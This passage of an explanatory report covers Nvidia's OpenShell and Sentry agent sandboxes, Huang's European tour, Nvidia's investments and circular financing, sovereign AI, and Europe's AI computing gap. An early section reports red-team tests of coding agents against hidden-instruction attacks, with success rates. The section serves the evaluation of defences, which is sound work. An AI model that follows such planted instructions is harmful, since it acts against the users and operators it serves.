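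Some of the criticism is now out of date. Controlplane Labs wanted Nvidia to put OpenShell in a foundation, and Nvidia contributed it to one, CNCF, in November. Controlplane Labs also objected that OpenShell gave agents real passwords, but the current version keeps them outside the sandbox. Red Hat, a software company that works with Nvidia, has brought OpenShell to its own AI platform, which is some evidence that it is useful beyond Nvidia's products. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia also argues that open tools let many defenders inspect, test and improve the controls.

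The objection about hardware is still strong. Nvidia built Sentry with DOCA, its software kit for BlueField processors, so a company has to buy Nvidia's chip to get the independent check. Part of Sentry is based on Envoy, an open-source program for handling network traffic, so a competitor could build something similar. Until one does, companies can get the strongest version of the architecture only from Nvidia, even though the software is an open project.

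This isn't necessarily bad for customers. One Hacker News commenter, replying to another who doubted that Nvidia would maintain OpenShell, argued that hardware sales give the company a reason to keep paying for free software. But Nvidia has less reason to make the software work equally well on a competitor's security chip, and a foundation can't force it to.

### Sandboxes from other companies

Companies have many alternatives to OpenShell. Claude Code and Codex combine a sandbox with permission rules and some automated review. Their sandboxes need less setup because they come with the agent, but a company that uses agents from several developers would have to manage several sets of rules. Anthropic also offers a separate tool, sandbox-runtime.

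Microsoft's eXecution Container converts one policy into the restrictions built into Windows, Linux and macOS. A Hacker News commenter said OpenShell doesn't meet the same need for cross-platform support. Docker, which many developers already use to run containers, has its own sandboxes for agents. Another commenter had built similar controls from ordinary Docker tools and thought OpenShell mostly suited large organizations with old access systems.

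Cloud companies can build limits on agents into the services where a customer's data is already stored. Nvidia draws two useful distinctions in its marketing, claiming first that most cloud sandboxes apply network rules to a whole container, whereas OpenShell also checks which program is making the connection. It also claims that customers can run OpenShell on their own hardware, while cloud services run agents' code on shared machines.

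In March, Ashley thought the cloud companies had about a year to match OpenShell's depth or lose this market to Nvidia. They have made some progress since then. By late October, Google's Agent Compute Engine had a sandbox that prevents the agent from accessing passwords for other services. By December, AWS was using automated reasoning to block forbidden tool calls.

### Independent security evaluations

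No outside laboratory appears to have published a full security evaluation of OpenShell or Sentry. In March, Ashley said that companies would need third-party audits and working examples in regulated industries, and that both were missing. Lasso's research is the closest thing to an outside test, but it covered NemoClaw and did not measure how often the controls succeed. CNCF requires an independent security audit before a project reaches its highest level, so OpenShell, which is now at the lowest level, may eventually get one.

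Competing products have had more outside testing, though Anthropic arranged the tests of its own product, auto mode. The safety company Apollo Research tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used some of the results to improve it. The share of attacks that auto mode missed fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex against hidden instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated review. Most of this difference probably comes from the models, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the latest Claude models even with the permission checks off. OpenAI released a new version of its review system shortly before Anthropic published the results.

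A good evaluation of OpenShell would test the same model with and without the controls to isolate their effect. It would also report how many legitimate tasks the agent finished, since a policy could stop every attack by blocking everything. Ordinary administrators should write the test policies, because policies written by Nvidia's engineers would leave out the mistakes that customers are likely to make.

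## Huang's appeal to Europe and Nvidia's investments there

Huang unveiled the designs in Berlin at the end of a European tour, during which he urged governments and companies to build more AI of their own and announced investments in local startups. Some of the companies Nvidia funds are also its customers.

### The argument in the keynote

Huang argued that Europe's skill in making machines gives it an advantage as AI moves from chatbots into factories, cars and robots. KSL quotes him as saying that no other region has dedicated itself to mechanical and electronic systems with the same precision. According to trend.at's *Nvidia-Chef Huang sieht großes Robotik-Potenzial in Europa* (2026), he said this work has also given Europe skills and data that suit physical AI, which operates machines such as robots and cars.

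Developers trained language models on huge amounts of internet text, but no similar collection of data exists for tasks such as fitting a car door. Manufacturers have some of this data in their designs, machine logs and quality tests. Developers can generate more in a digital twin, a detailed simulation of a real factory, where a robot can attempt a task millions of times without breaking anything. These simulations need a lot of GPU time. Europe has only about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, compared with 75% in the US, and Huang offered DSX POD as a quick way to add more.

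The last step of this argument is the weakest, because a European robot maker needs computing power but not necessarily in Europe. It could rent GPUs in Texas for a week-long training job, since an extra tenth of a second in transmission wouldn't matter. Robots on a production line have to react faster than that, but processors in the robot or the factory can handle those reactions. Local data centers are more useful when foreign capacity is scarce or when a company doesn't want its designs to leave Europe, so control is at least as important a reason to build them as engineering.

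The German company Agile Robots plans to work with Nvidia to make 1,000 to 2,000 small humanoid robots in 2027. Ola Källenius, the chief executive of Mercedes-Benz, another Nvidia partner, said self-driving technology could eliminate road deaths caused by human error, according to ABC News.

Huang appeared on stage with Microducks, 25-centimeter walking robots from the French startup Pollen Robotics. When he told them to take a nap, three dropped to the floor at once, but a fourth needed further prompting. Liang thinks the demonstration exposed limits in how well robots move and follow instructions. But small robots on a stage are weak evidence about factory robots, which usually repeat a narrow task in a controlled space.

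### His warnings about Germany

Huang had been much blunter a few days earlier. He said nothing pained him more than seeing a country as technically capable as Germany so far behind, and suggested that Europeans overthink things. He said Germany had plenty of talent and should just get started.

Reports disagree about where he said this. RT's *黄仁勋：德国如今在技术领域远远落后，让我感到痛心* (2026) places the remark in Berlin on 19 October, while 观察者网's *黄仁勋惋惜：痛心，一个科技水平顶尖的国家却在科技领域远远落后* (2026) attributes it to an interview in London. London is more likely, because Euronews' *Nvidia-Chef in Berlin* (2026) reported the remark before noon on 19 October, and Rundschau Online's *„Nichts schmerzt mich mehr“: Nvidia-Chef sieht Deutschland „so weit abgehängt“* (2026) carried it before Huang appeared in Berlin.

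Later that day, Huang joined Chancellor Friedrich Merz on stage at the Invest in Germany Summit. The event took place at Kraftwerk Berlin, a former power station, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Bundesregierung und Nvidia wollen KI in der Industrie vorantreiben* (2026). Huang criticized Europe's approach to regulation there, saying, "There's nothing to regulate if the industry doesn't thrive," as quoted in Basu's *Nvidia's global power play* (2026).

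That line is effective but not quite right, because the European Union's AI Act also covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. Regulators would still have work to do if Europe produced no AI. Huang's point is better as a warning about costs, since rules that a large American company can easily afford to follow may be a serious burden for a startup with 20 employees.

Two days later, in the keynote, Huang was upbeat: "Europe's AI economy is starting, and it's accelerating." This is consistent with his earlier warning, because a region can grow quickly and still be far behind. He was also speaking to developers and investors who might buy Nvidia's products, whereas at the summit he had addressed a head of government who can change rules. He still kept up some of the pressure on the day of the keynote, calling on German business to concentrate fully on using AI, according to ntv's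 *Nvidia-Chef fordert von deutscher Wirtschaft Fokus auf Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026).

Before the keynote, Huang mostly blamed Europe's position on overthinking and regulation, but on stage he offered a product for a shortage of computing power. These problems need different solutions. Containers that take two weeks to install won't do much about caution, and lighter rules on AI systems won't supply the land or electricity for data centers. Both problems may well exist, but Huang didn't say how much each contributes.

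### The German response

Merz largely agreed with Huang. He said Germany wanted to be among the world's most advanced places for using AI in industry, according to *Germany signs AI partnership with Nvidia at Berlin investment summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). He called the Mittelstand, Germany's many small and medium-sized companies, the country's biggest advantage and asked them to let AI use their data. He also insisted that Germany was acting from a position of strength, BÖRSE ONLINE reported.

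Two German ministries also signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia to develop AI models for robots and industrial plants, according to ntv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026). About a dozen German companies were due to take part, including Siemens, Audi and the AI developer Black Forest Labs, according to *Federal Government announces AI partnership with Nvidia* (2026) on Germany's official information portal. Euronews' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns Germany is falling behind in AI race* (2026) describes the aim as getting AI products into German industry faster.

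Such declarations don't normally commit anyone to spending money, and Stanciuc reports that the economy ministry gave no further details. The announced aims are robotics, manufacturing and self-driving cars. They match the engineering part of Huang's argument but include no target for new computing capacity, which he presented as missing.

In 观察者网's *“世界科先声”编译：“没技术，谈啥监管？”黄仁勋点完德国，又提中国是“世界唯一”* (2026), a Chinese translation of Huang's conversation with Merz, Merz jokes that if they swapped jobs, he would put on a leather jacket, fly to Berlin and tell the chancellor he was ready to invest. Huang replies that he is doing exactly that, and that nobody will invest more in Germany than Nvidia.

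Nvidia says it invested almost $1 billion in Germany over the past year. Made for Germany, a business initiative founded by Siemens and Deutsche Bank, says its roughly 150 members invested more than €200 billion there in 2025. That is an average of about €1.3 billion each, so Huang's boast is wrong if he meant it literally. Companies and investors including Siemens and Deutsche Bank also estimated that Germany could attract up to €4.1 trillion of investment in AI, energy and defense by 2035, though nobody has promised to spend that money.

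German companies had worked with Nvidia long before the summit. Huang said that a partnership with ELSA took Nvidia from computer games into professional workstations in 2000, and that Audi brought it into cars in 2005. Siemens has agreed to work with Nvidia on factories run by AI. Huang resigned as chief executive in November, but Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later, on 23 November, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

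### Where the $10 billion figure comes from

News reports differ on whether Nvidia has invested about $10 billion in Europe or committed to invest it. ABC News reports that Huang said Nvidia had invested $10 billion in the past year, and Trend.at quotes him as saying "nearly" $10 billion. Tsai writes that Nvidia has committed nearly $10 billion, including a recent $2 billion, and Tech.eu's *Nvidia invests in four German startups as part of $10BN European investment* (2026) calls the whole amount a pledge.

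Huang's remarks in Paris on 13 October explain most of the difference. He said Nvidia had invested $8 billion in Europe over the past year and would announce another $2 billion within a week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia plans $2 billion in new European AI investments*. By the keynote, he was apparently counting both amounts.

"Committed" is therefore the safer word for the total. Companies usually announce an investment before they transfer all the money, and on 20 October Stanciuc described the German deals as investments that Nvidia intended to make. At least part of the $2 billion was probably still unpaid when Huang spoke in Berlin. The other $8 billion may be mostly spent, but Nvidia doesn't appear to have published a list of payments to confirm this.

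ABC News says the total covers "startups and partners", so it probably includes the $1 billion that Nvidia agreed to invest in Nokia in October 2025.

Huang said in the keynote that Nvidia had announced stakes in 14 startups in the previous week. The table lists 13 of them. Nvidia may have announced the 14th at another stop on the tour, such as Stockholm or Dublin.

| Country | Companies | What they do |
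|---|---|---|
| France | Doctolib | Medical appointments and administration |
| France | Entalpic | AI for chemistry and materials |
| France | Genesis AI | AI for robots |
| France | Pigment | Business planning software |
| Germany | Agile Robots | Robots |
| Germany | Avelios Medical | Hospital software |
| Germany | Mirelo | AI-generated sound for video |
| Germany | Reflex Aerospace | Satellites |
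| Britain | Five startups | Various |

If the $2 billion covered only these 14 startups, the average would be about $143 million. Trend.at's summary describes the whole $10 billion as going into the 14 companies, or about $714 million each, but it combines two separate sentences from Huang's speech. Nvidia also owns shares in the German robot maker Neura Robotics and in Black Forest Labs.

Nvidia gave Britain computing power as well as money. Tech.eu's *Nvidia to invest in four French startups, makes $250M UK compute donation* (2026) values the computing power at $250 million. Donated computing power is worth less to the recipient than the same amount in cash, because the recipient can't use it to pay salaries or buy a competitor's chips.

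In France, Huang joked that he was "the biggest VC [venture capitalist] in Europe". Nvidia's European investments are large for the startups but modest for Nvidia. It put $30 billion into OpenAI in February 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia plans $2B in European AI deals in the next week*), three times the total for Europe.

### What Nvidia gains

Butcher (2026) argues in *Jensen's Paris, London, Berlin tour is hoovering up useful startups... for Nvidia* that the investments fit Nvidia's own plans. Robots are the clearest case. Huang expects physical AI, especially humanoid robots, to be Nvidia's next huge market, according to IT之家's *黄仁勋又出手了，英伟达拟再砸20亿美元加码欧洲AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report. Nvidia already leads in processors and software for robots, so a successful European robot maker is likely to become a good customer.

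In a second comment piece, *Nvidia is love-bombing European startups*, Butcher (2026) likewise sees a deliberate strategy behind the apparent generosity. Large companies often fund startups that could increase demand for their products. The startups can benefit too, as long as they remain free to buy from other suppliers.

Nvidia also needs new kinds of customers. Basu writes that Huang is trying to build a market among governments and institutions just as neoclouds, another large group of buyers, look financially shaky. Shares and bonds of the neocloud CoreWeave, which Nvidia has also funded, had plunged by October. Government orders could replace some lost neocloud orders, and governments are less likely to run out of money.

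### How circular financing works

Critics object most to Nvidia's investments in companies that buy its chips. They call this circular financing, because some of the money returns to Nvidia as revenue.

Suppose Nvidia pays $100 million for shares in a startup, which then spends $80 million on Nvidia hardware. Nvidia keeps roughly 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs, so this hardware costs about $20 million to make. The second column shows what happens if the startup also borrows $300 million and buys more hardware. The example leaves out taxes, Nvidia's other expenses and the share that server makers take.

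| | No loans | $300 million in loans |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's investment | $100m | $100m |
| Nvidia hardware bought | $80m | $320m |
| Cost of making the hardware | $20m | $80m |
| Nvidia's gross profit | $60m | $240m |
| Change in Nvidia's cash | −$40m | +$140m |

Without loans, Nvidia ends up with $40 million less cash, shares it bought for $100 million, and $80 million in reported sales. There is nothing wrong with this if the startup uses the hardware to serve paying customers. But an investor who looks only at the sales might think outside demand for Nvidia's chips had grown by $80 million, even though Nvidia supplied the money.

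With loans, Nvidia ends up with $140 million more in cash even if its shares in the startup later become worthless. The lenders carry most of the risk. If the startup failed, they could lose up to $300 million and might refuse to lend to similar companies, which would reduce Nvidia's future sales.

Mistral, a French AI developer, is the clearest European example in these reports. IT之家 reports that Nvidia has invested in Mistral and supplies the chips for its data centers, and that Mistral trained its latest model on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. Nvidia has also invested in the European neoclouds Nscale and Nebius. The objection is much weaker for Doctolib, which sells software to doctors and probably spends only a small part of its budget on AI chips.

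Nvidia answered this criticism in a memo to financial analysts in November 2025, before most of these European deals. It said that its investments were small compared with its revenue, and that the companies it funds raise most of their money from other investors and earn most of their revenue from other customers.

The first point is convincing for Europe. Nvidia's revenue was about $216 billion in its financial year to January 2026, so even if all $10 billion came back as chip sales in one year, it would be less than 5% of that revenue. The concern is more serious worldwide, because the OpenAI investment alone equals about 14% of that revenue.

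The point about other investors is less reassuring. In the example with loans, Nvidia's money could pay for at most 31% of the hardware, so outsiders supply most of the funding. But some of them may be willing to lend because Nvidia has invested, and they would all depend on the same demand for AI. The most important question is whether the startup's own customers pay enough to cover its debts. Investors could judge this better if Nvidia published how much each company in its portfolio spends on Nvidia chips.

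### Who controls a sovereign data center

Sovereign AI is the idea that a country should build and control its own AI computing, data and models. Huang told the Berlin summit that data is a national resource that Germany should use at home instead of exporting. He warned Germans against giving away their knowledge and values and then buying them back as imported intelligence, BÖRSE ONLINE reported.

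When a European company owns and runs a data center, it decides who may use the computers and where to store the data, and European courts have authority over it. Renting from an American cloud company gives less protection, even if the servers are in Frankfurt. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities order such a company to hand over data it controls in other countries. Nvidia doesn't get access to the data that its chips process, so buying its chips doesn't create the same problem.

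Models can also be under local control. Huang has encouraged Europe to catch up by developing open models, which cost less to use and which developers can adapt to local languages. A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it even if its developer goes bankrupt or changes prices. In Berlin, Nvidia offered a package for sovereign AI that combines its chips with its new family of open-weight models.

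Basu, by contrast, concludes that countries seeking independence in AI may become more reliant than ever on one American company. They would need Nvidia for replacement parts, software updates and the next generation of chips. Much of their software would also use CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for GPUs, so switching to another company's chips could mean months of rewriting and testing.

The US government can restrict these supplies too, even to close allies. In January 2025 it announced export rules that would have capped sales of advanced AI chips to several EU countries, including Poland and Portugal, while exempting others such as Germany and France. It withdrew the rules in May 2025, before the limits took effect.

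After a cutoff, a data center's installed racks would keep running, but the damage would grow as parts failed and competitors elsewhere moved to better chips. If an operator normally replaced a fifth of its GPUs each year, two years without deliveries would leave 40% of them past their planned retirement. A country still building its first large sites would suffer sooner.

Buying some chips from AMD or Google would give a European operator more bargaining power over price. It would do little to reduce the operator's exposure to American export rules, because both companies are also American. Europe has no company that makes comparable AI chips on a similar scale, so no supplier can offer full independence in the near future.

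The two sides are therefore mostly talking about different kinds of control. A European operator gives a hospital most of what it needs to control who can read its patients' records, even if every chip comes from Nvidia. It does not protect a defense ministry from losing access to new chips during a dispute with Washington. Huang's warning about imported intelligence is sensible advice on data and models, but the hardware he proposes is also imported.

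### The Greenpeace protest

Greenpeace protesters interrupted the keynote with a banner urging Huang to "clean up" his business. ABC News reports no more specific demands. It says Huang promised to talk to the protesters later and asked security staff not to be rough when removing them.

The banner probably referred to the pollution from making and running AI chips. In 2025, Greenpeace East Asia asked Nvidia and other AI companies to move their supply chains to 100% renewable electricity by 2030. Its report *Chipping Point* estimated that manufacturing AI chips used 984 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than four times as much as in 2023. A data center drawing 112 megawatts would use about the same amount in a year.

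Nvidia's DSX announcements about water and power don't address this demand, because they concern data centers, not chip factories. Manufacturing still uses far less electricity than the finished chips do. A 1-gigawatt data center running at full power would use as much electricity in six weeks as Greenpeace estimates chip production uses in a year. Clean electricity for data centers would therefore reduce emissions more than a cleaner supply chain, although Nvidia has more influence over its suppliers than over its customers' power contracts.

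The protest also reflected wider public opposition to AI, which IT之家 notes was growing at the time of Huang's tour and included fears about losing control of AI models and about the environmental effects of data centers. For DSX POD, local opposition could matter more than the Berlin protest, because residents who object to a data center can delay its permits by more time than factory assembly saves.

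## How large Europe's computing gap is and what causes it

The figures behind Huang's appeal in Berlin put about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity in Europe and about 75% in the United States. ABC News didn't name a source for them, but both originally came from the research group Epoch AI and were about 17 months old when Huang spoke. The 5% seems to cover only the European Union, which leaves out Britain and Norway.

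### Where the 5% and 75% come from

Epoch AI keeps a list of GPU clusters, with the location and estimated performance of each. In May 2025, the US had about three-quarters of the total performance and China had 15%. The EU had roughly 5%, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *AI data centres in Europe*, which cites Epoch AI's research.

Pilz, Rahman and colleagues (2025) estimate in *GPU Clusters* that the list covers only 10–20% of the world's cluster performance, although they think the split between countries is broadly right. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data as a lower bound. If China has more computing power than the list shows, everyone else's share is smaller than it appears.

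Other well-known figures probably come from the same measurement. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote in September 2026 that the EU has less than 5% of the world's AI computing power and the US has 75%, according to 冯 (2026), in *不足5%！欧洲AI算力全球占比悬殊，德拉吉呼吁欧洲大规模建设AI数据中心*. Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* (2025) reports that the US has 17 times the EU's capacity, which would give the EU 4.4% if the US has 75%. The chart beside that figure cites a study of AI supercomputers based on Epoch AI's list.

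Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a project on Europe's future with AI, counts Britain and Norway as part of Europe. It also puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 5%, down from 6–7% in early 2025. It predicts that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centers by the end of 2026. The world had about 30 gigawatts at the start of the year, and that capacity was more than doubling annually. At that rate, 2 gigawatts would be about 3% of the total by December, so the commonly cited 5% may now be too high.

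| Measure | Date | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance of known GPU clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75% | About 5% (EU) |
| AI chips, by the country where they ended up | 2022 to October 2026 | 72% | Part of the 18% outside the US and China |
| AI chips, by owner | End of 2025 | 71% for five companies alone | Part of the other 29% |
| Power of all data centers | 2026 | 43% | 11% for Germany and Britain alone |

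The second and third rows come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The American share is fairly reliable because it is about the same on all three AI measures, but small shares are much less reliable. China, for example, has 15% of known cluster performance and about 10% of chips by destination, but just over 5% by ownership, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Europe's 5% could easily be off by a couple of percentage points.

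The last row uses IDCA's *Global Data Center Report (2026)*, which counts 29.2 gigawatts of data centers of every kind in the US, 5.5 in Germany and 2.0 in Britain. Such totals are also rough. Hacker, in *NVIDIA and Deutsche Telekom Partner to Advance Germany's Sovereign AI*, cites a forecast that German demand will triple to 5 gigawatts in five years, which implies only about 1.7 gigawatts in 2025, compared with IDCA's 5.5.

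Europe is much closer to the US in total data center capacity than in AI computing. The American share of all data center capacity is only twice Europe's, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2025). Europe can evidently build data centers, so the AI gap must be partly due to something specific to very large sites or to the companies that order them.

### Waits for a grid connection

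A 100-megawatt data centre needs a connection to the high-voltage grid, and often new lines and substations. A new data centre in Europe can wait seven to ten years for a grid connection, according to *黄仁勋与德拉吉警告欧洲AI掉队* (2026), an analysis by the Chinese business website 虎嗅网. The energy research group Ember gave the same range in 2025 for Europe's five main hubs: Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin.

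| Place | Connection for a large new site | Average wholesale electricity price, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 7–10 years around Frankfurt | About €89 per megawatt-hour |
| Ireland | Almost no new offers in Dublin until 2028 | Over €100 |
| Netherlands | 7–10 years around Amsterdam | About €87 |
| Northern Norway and Sweden | Can be under two years where hydropower is plentiful | Under €25 |

Data centers used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. In December 2025, the Irish energy regulator set a rule that new data centers must provide generators or batteries that can cover their full demand. In the Netherlands, thousands of businesses of all kinds are waiting for a new or larger grid connection, and Amsterdam has barred new data centers until at least 2030.

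The Nordic figure is based on a planned site near Narvik in northern Norway. Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker announced the site in July 2025 and aimed to have 100,000 GPUs there by the end of 2026. The figure doesn't represent the whole region, since Stockholm has had its own grid shortages for years.

Draghi gives a much shorter time for Germany, 42 months to build a data center, compared with 24 in the US. He attributes the difference mainly to permits and grid connections. Both German figures can be right, because projects that open today requested power when the queue was shorter, while the longer range applies to developers who request it around Frankfurt now.

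Limited grid capacity has led Microsoft and Amazon to pull out of data center projects in Europe. Nscale planned to open a data center at Loughton, northeast of London, in 2027, with Microsoft as the main customer. Microsoft withdrew in October 2026 because the site won't get power until after 2030, 虎嗅网 reports. Amazon dropped a plan to put €300 million of AI server racks in Dublin because the local grid couldn't support them. Microsoft and Amazon have plenty of money and customers, so in these cases the grid alone was enough to stop a project.

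### Electricity prices

Electricity costs two to three times as much in the EU as in the US, according to 虎嗅网. High prices are a common explanation for Europe's computing gap, but the wait for a grid connection is a stronger one.

*Tomorrow's market today*, a paper from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), compares the price of electricity with the revenue AI chips can generate from it. In 2025 a megawatt-hour cost about $95 on Europe's wholesale markets. A server full of the newest chips could use it to generate about $8,540 in rental revenue at Amazon's list prices, roughly 90 times the cost of the electricity.

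List prices exaggerate the ratio of revenue to electricity cost. At $8,540 per megawatt-hour, they come to about $75 million per megawatt-year, nearly twice Huang's already generous figure. But at the $20 million per megawatt-year that IREN gets on three-year contracts, revenue would still be about 24 times the cost of the electricity.

Cheap power matters more when margins are thin. A megawatt of computers running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours. Paying €89 per megawatt-hour instead of €25 adds about €560,000 ($640,000) a year, before cooling and grid fees. This is 6% of the $11.5 million annual surplus estimated earlier for IREN's three-year price, but more than half of the $1.2 million surplus under its contract with Microsoft. High power prices therefore won't stop a developer that has customers during a shortage, but they could determine where a company puts its less profitable work.

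Costs vary too much within Europe to explain a computing gap across the whole continent. Draghi says an AI data center in Sweden costs only about a tenth more to build than one in China.

### Permits and local opposition

The European Commission's *The future of EU cloud policy* (2025) lists long and unpredictable permitting as a barrier, along with access to energy, and describes the national, regional and local rules as complex and fragmented. A developer usually needs separate approvals for the land, the building, the backup generators and water use, and an objection to one can delay the others. Finland, for instance, halted work on a Google data center over forest clearing, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网).

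The delay from permits alone is hard to estimate because developers often apply for them while waiting for a grid connection. If the permit takes three years and the connection takes seven, halving the permit time doesn't make the data center open any sooner. Permit delays matter most at sites that already have power.

Opposition also blocked or delayed at least 75 American projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026, according to AI Policy Bulletin (2026). The US has kept its lead anyway, partly because it has so many more projects.

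### Capital, buyers and cloud companies

From 2020 to 2025, 34% of American venture capital went into AI, compared with 18% of European venture capital, according to 虎嗅网. The difference mostly affects startups. Large data centers rely more on loans, and lenders want to know who will pay the rent.

Draghi considers scattered demand the main obstacle. American cloud companies and AI developers sign long contracts for huge amounts of computing, which builders can use to get bank loans. Demand in Europe is spread over millions of companies, and even the large ones tend to buy a year at a time because they don't know how fast they will adopt AI. As a result, neoclouds such as Nscale sell most of their capacity to American customers.

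interface, a European think tank on technology policy, has a similar worry about the large public clusters that the EU plans. Operators of such clusters often rely on one big customer, usually a leading AI developer, and most of those are in the US. The Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones FAQ* replies that Europe has no lack of demand. The think tank cites a forecast by the consulting firm McKinsey that European data center demand will rise from about 10 gigawatts in 2024 to 35 by 2030.

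These positions are compatible because thousands of companies may together want 25 more gigawatts even if none of them is willing to sign a ten-year contract for 100 megawatts. Draghi proposes that companies combine their orders. ASML, Capgemini, Amadeus and other European companies have already committed to buy computing from Mistral for several years, to help finance 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030.

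Europe also has no cloud company on the scale of Amazon, Microsoft or Google. According to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), EU providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and hasn't recovered, while three foreign companies control over 70% of that market. A company of that size can order a site before it has customers for all of it, because its other businesses can use the spare capacity or cover the loss.

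This explains who owns Europe's AI capacity better than it explains why there is so little of it, because American cloud companies build in Europe too. Draghi notes that most of the data centers now under construction in Europe serve American technology companies.

A shortage of money is probably more a result of the other problems than a cause of the gap. Poland Insight's *Why Is Europe Losing the AI Race?* cites an estimate by the insurer Allianz Trade that tripling Europe's data center capacity would cost €100 billion on top of an existing €200 billion plan. Tripling McKinsey's figure of 10 gigawatts would mean adding about 20, which would cost $1 trillion at Huang's $50 billion per gigawatt. The Allianz figure must therefore leave out most of the AI chips or assume that many of the sites are ordinary data centers. Either amount would be hard to raise without long-term contracts and a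 date when power will be available.

### What Europe is building

| Project | Size | Status in late 2026 | Expected start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 Nvidia-based supercomputers in 23 countries | 400 to over 8,000 GPUs, where Nvidia gave a number | In development as of June | Varies |
| Deutsche Telekom's industrial AI cloud, Munich | About 10,000 GPUs | Running | Opened in February 2026 |
| EU AI gigafactories | Five, each equal to at least 100,000 H100 chips | Planned | 2027 for Germany's, by an early target |
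| Fluidstack campus, France | 1 gigawatt | Planned | 2028 |
| Sesterce, two sites in eastern France | 600 megawatts, later 1.2 gigawatts | Planned | 2028, then 2030 |
| Nscale and Aker, Narvik | 100,000 GPUs | Announced in July 2025 | Target of end of 2026 |
| Nscale, Loughton | Britain's largest sovereign AI site, as planned | Lost Microsoft as its main customer | After 2030 instead of 2027 |

The two French commercial projects are on Epoch AI's list, which rates them as likely but dates from 2025.

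The 35 supercomputers hardly change Europe's share of the world's computing power. *Europe deploys a record 35 new Nvidia AI supercomputers* (Gibson, 2026) gives GPU counts for four of them: more than 8,000 for IT4LIA in Italy, 1,000 for Blue Swan in Bavaria, over 850 for HammerHAI in Stuttgart, and 400 for Mimer in Sweden. Together these four have about 10,250 GPUs, as many as 20 DSX PODs, and their Blackwell chips are a generation older than the pod's. Mimer has fewer GPUs than a single pod. Such machines are still valuable to researchers, who often need a few hundred GPUs for a month.

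Deutsche Telekom's project is about as large as those four combined. Nvidia announced it in June 2025, and Telekom opened it about eight months later in an existing underground data center in Munich. This is strong evidence that a German company can install thousands of GPUs quickly by conventional methods once it has a building and power.

The gigafactories are the EU's largest public effort. The EU has pledged €20 billion to help build them, Science|Business reports. They will be four times as large as the biggest of the EU's 19 "AI Factories", which are public computing centers, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* (2025).

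The official minimum for a gigafactory, 100,000 H100s, is less than it seems because the H100 is a chip from 2022. By Epoch AI's conversion, that equals about 40,000 of the GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems, which would draw roughly 100 megawatts. Five gigafactories of the minimum size would need about half a gigawatt, a quarter of Europe's present AI capacity. None appears to be running yet, and given European construction times, 2027 looks optimistic for Germany's.

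Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's computing capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 by 2031, mostly through commercial projects. France would have 37% of that, and Norway and Germany 9% each. Europe's share of global capacity would still be only slightly above 5%, because other regions are growing too. The forecast assumes that companies and governments complete most of the sites they have announced, so a few more cases like Loughton would lower it.

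### EU measures to speed up construction

The main proposal is the Cloud and AI Development Act, which the European Commission published on 3 June 2026. Its goals are to triple data center capacity in five to seven years and to meet the EU's full need for capacity by 2035.

Under the proposal, each country where developers are adding data centers would designate acceleration zones for them. A developer in a zone would deal with one information point and get a simpler permit procedure. The Commission could also name strategic projects, which would get extra support if they were especially innovative or sustainable, or spread capacity more evenly across the EU. The act would also set four levels of sovereignty for cloud services, and public bodies would have to use the higher levels for sensitive work.

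The act doesn't provide for new power lines, which the Commission leaves mostly to its European Grids Package. The package describes how countries can reorganize their queues for grid connections. Many grid operators serve applicants in the order they applied, so a speculative project with no customers can hold a place ahead of one that is ready to build. Giving priority to ready projects would help serious developers without new cables, but it wouldn't increase the power available.

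No part of the act was in force by December 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must first agree on it, and AI Policy Bulletin reported that negotiations were still under way on 9 November. Several European organizations support the act, while other organizations, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). An article highlighted by AI Policy Bulletin argues that faster permits could provoke a backlash unless towns get a say and a share of the benefits.

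Tripling capacity in six years requires growth of about 20% a year. World AI capacity is growing several times faster, so the EU could meet its target and still fall further behind in AI capacity if most of the new sites held ordinary servers.

### Whether DSX POD addresses the causes

The table applies Nvidia's installation times, six months or as little as 14 days, to four kinds of site. It assumes the pods are ready by the time the site is.

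| Site | Conventional | With DSX POD | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power arrives after 7 years, installation starts then | 90 months | 84.5 months | 5.5 months (6%) |
| Power arrives after 7 years, crews install racks beforehand | 85 months | 84.5 months | 0.5 months (under 1%) |
| Draghi's 42-month German project | 42 months | 36.5 months | 5.5 months (13%) |
| Old industrial site with power but no hall | 24 months | 12.5 months | 11.5 months (48%) |

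The second row is the most realistic for a developer in Frankfurt or Amsterdam, because crews can install conventional racks while the developer waits for a connection. If they then spent a month on tests, the pod would save about two weeks. At Loughton, the connection will come at least three years later than planned, and faster installation cannot make up for that delay.

The German row assumes that the last six months of the project are installation and that everything else stays the same.

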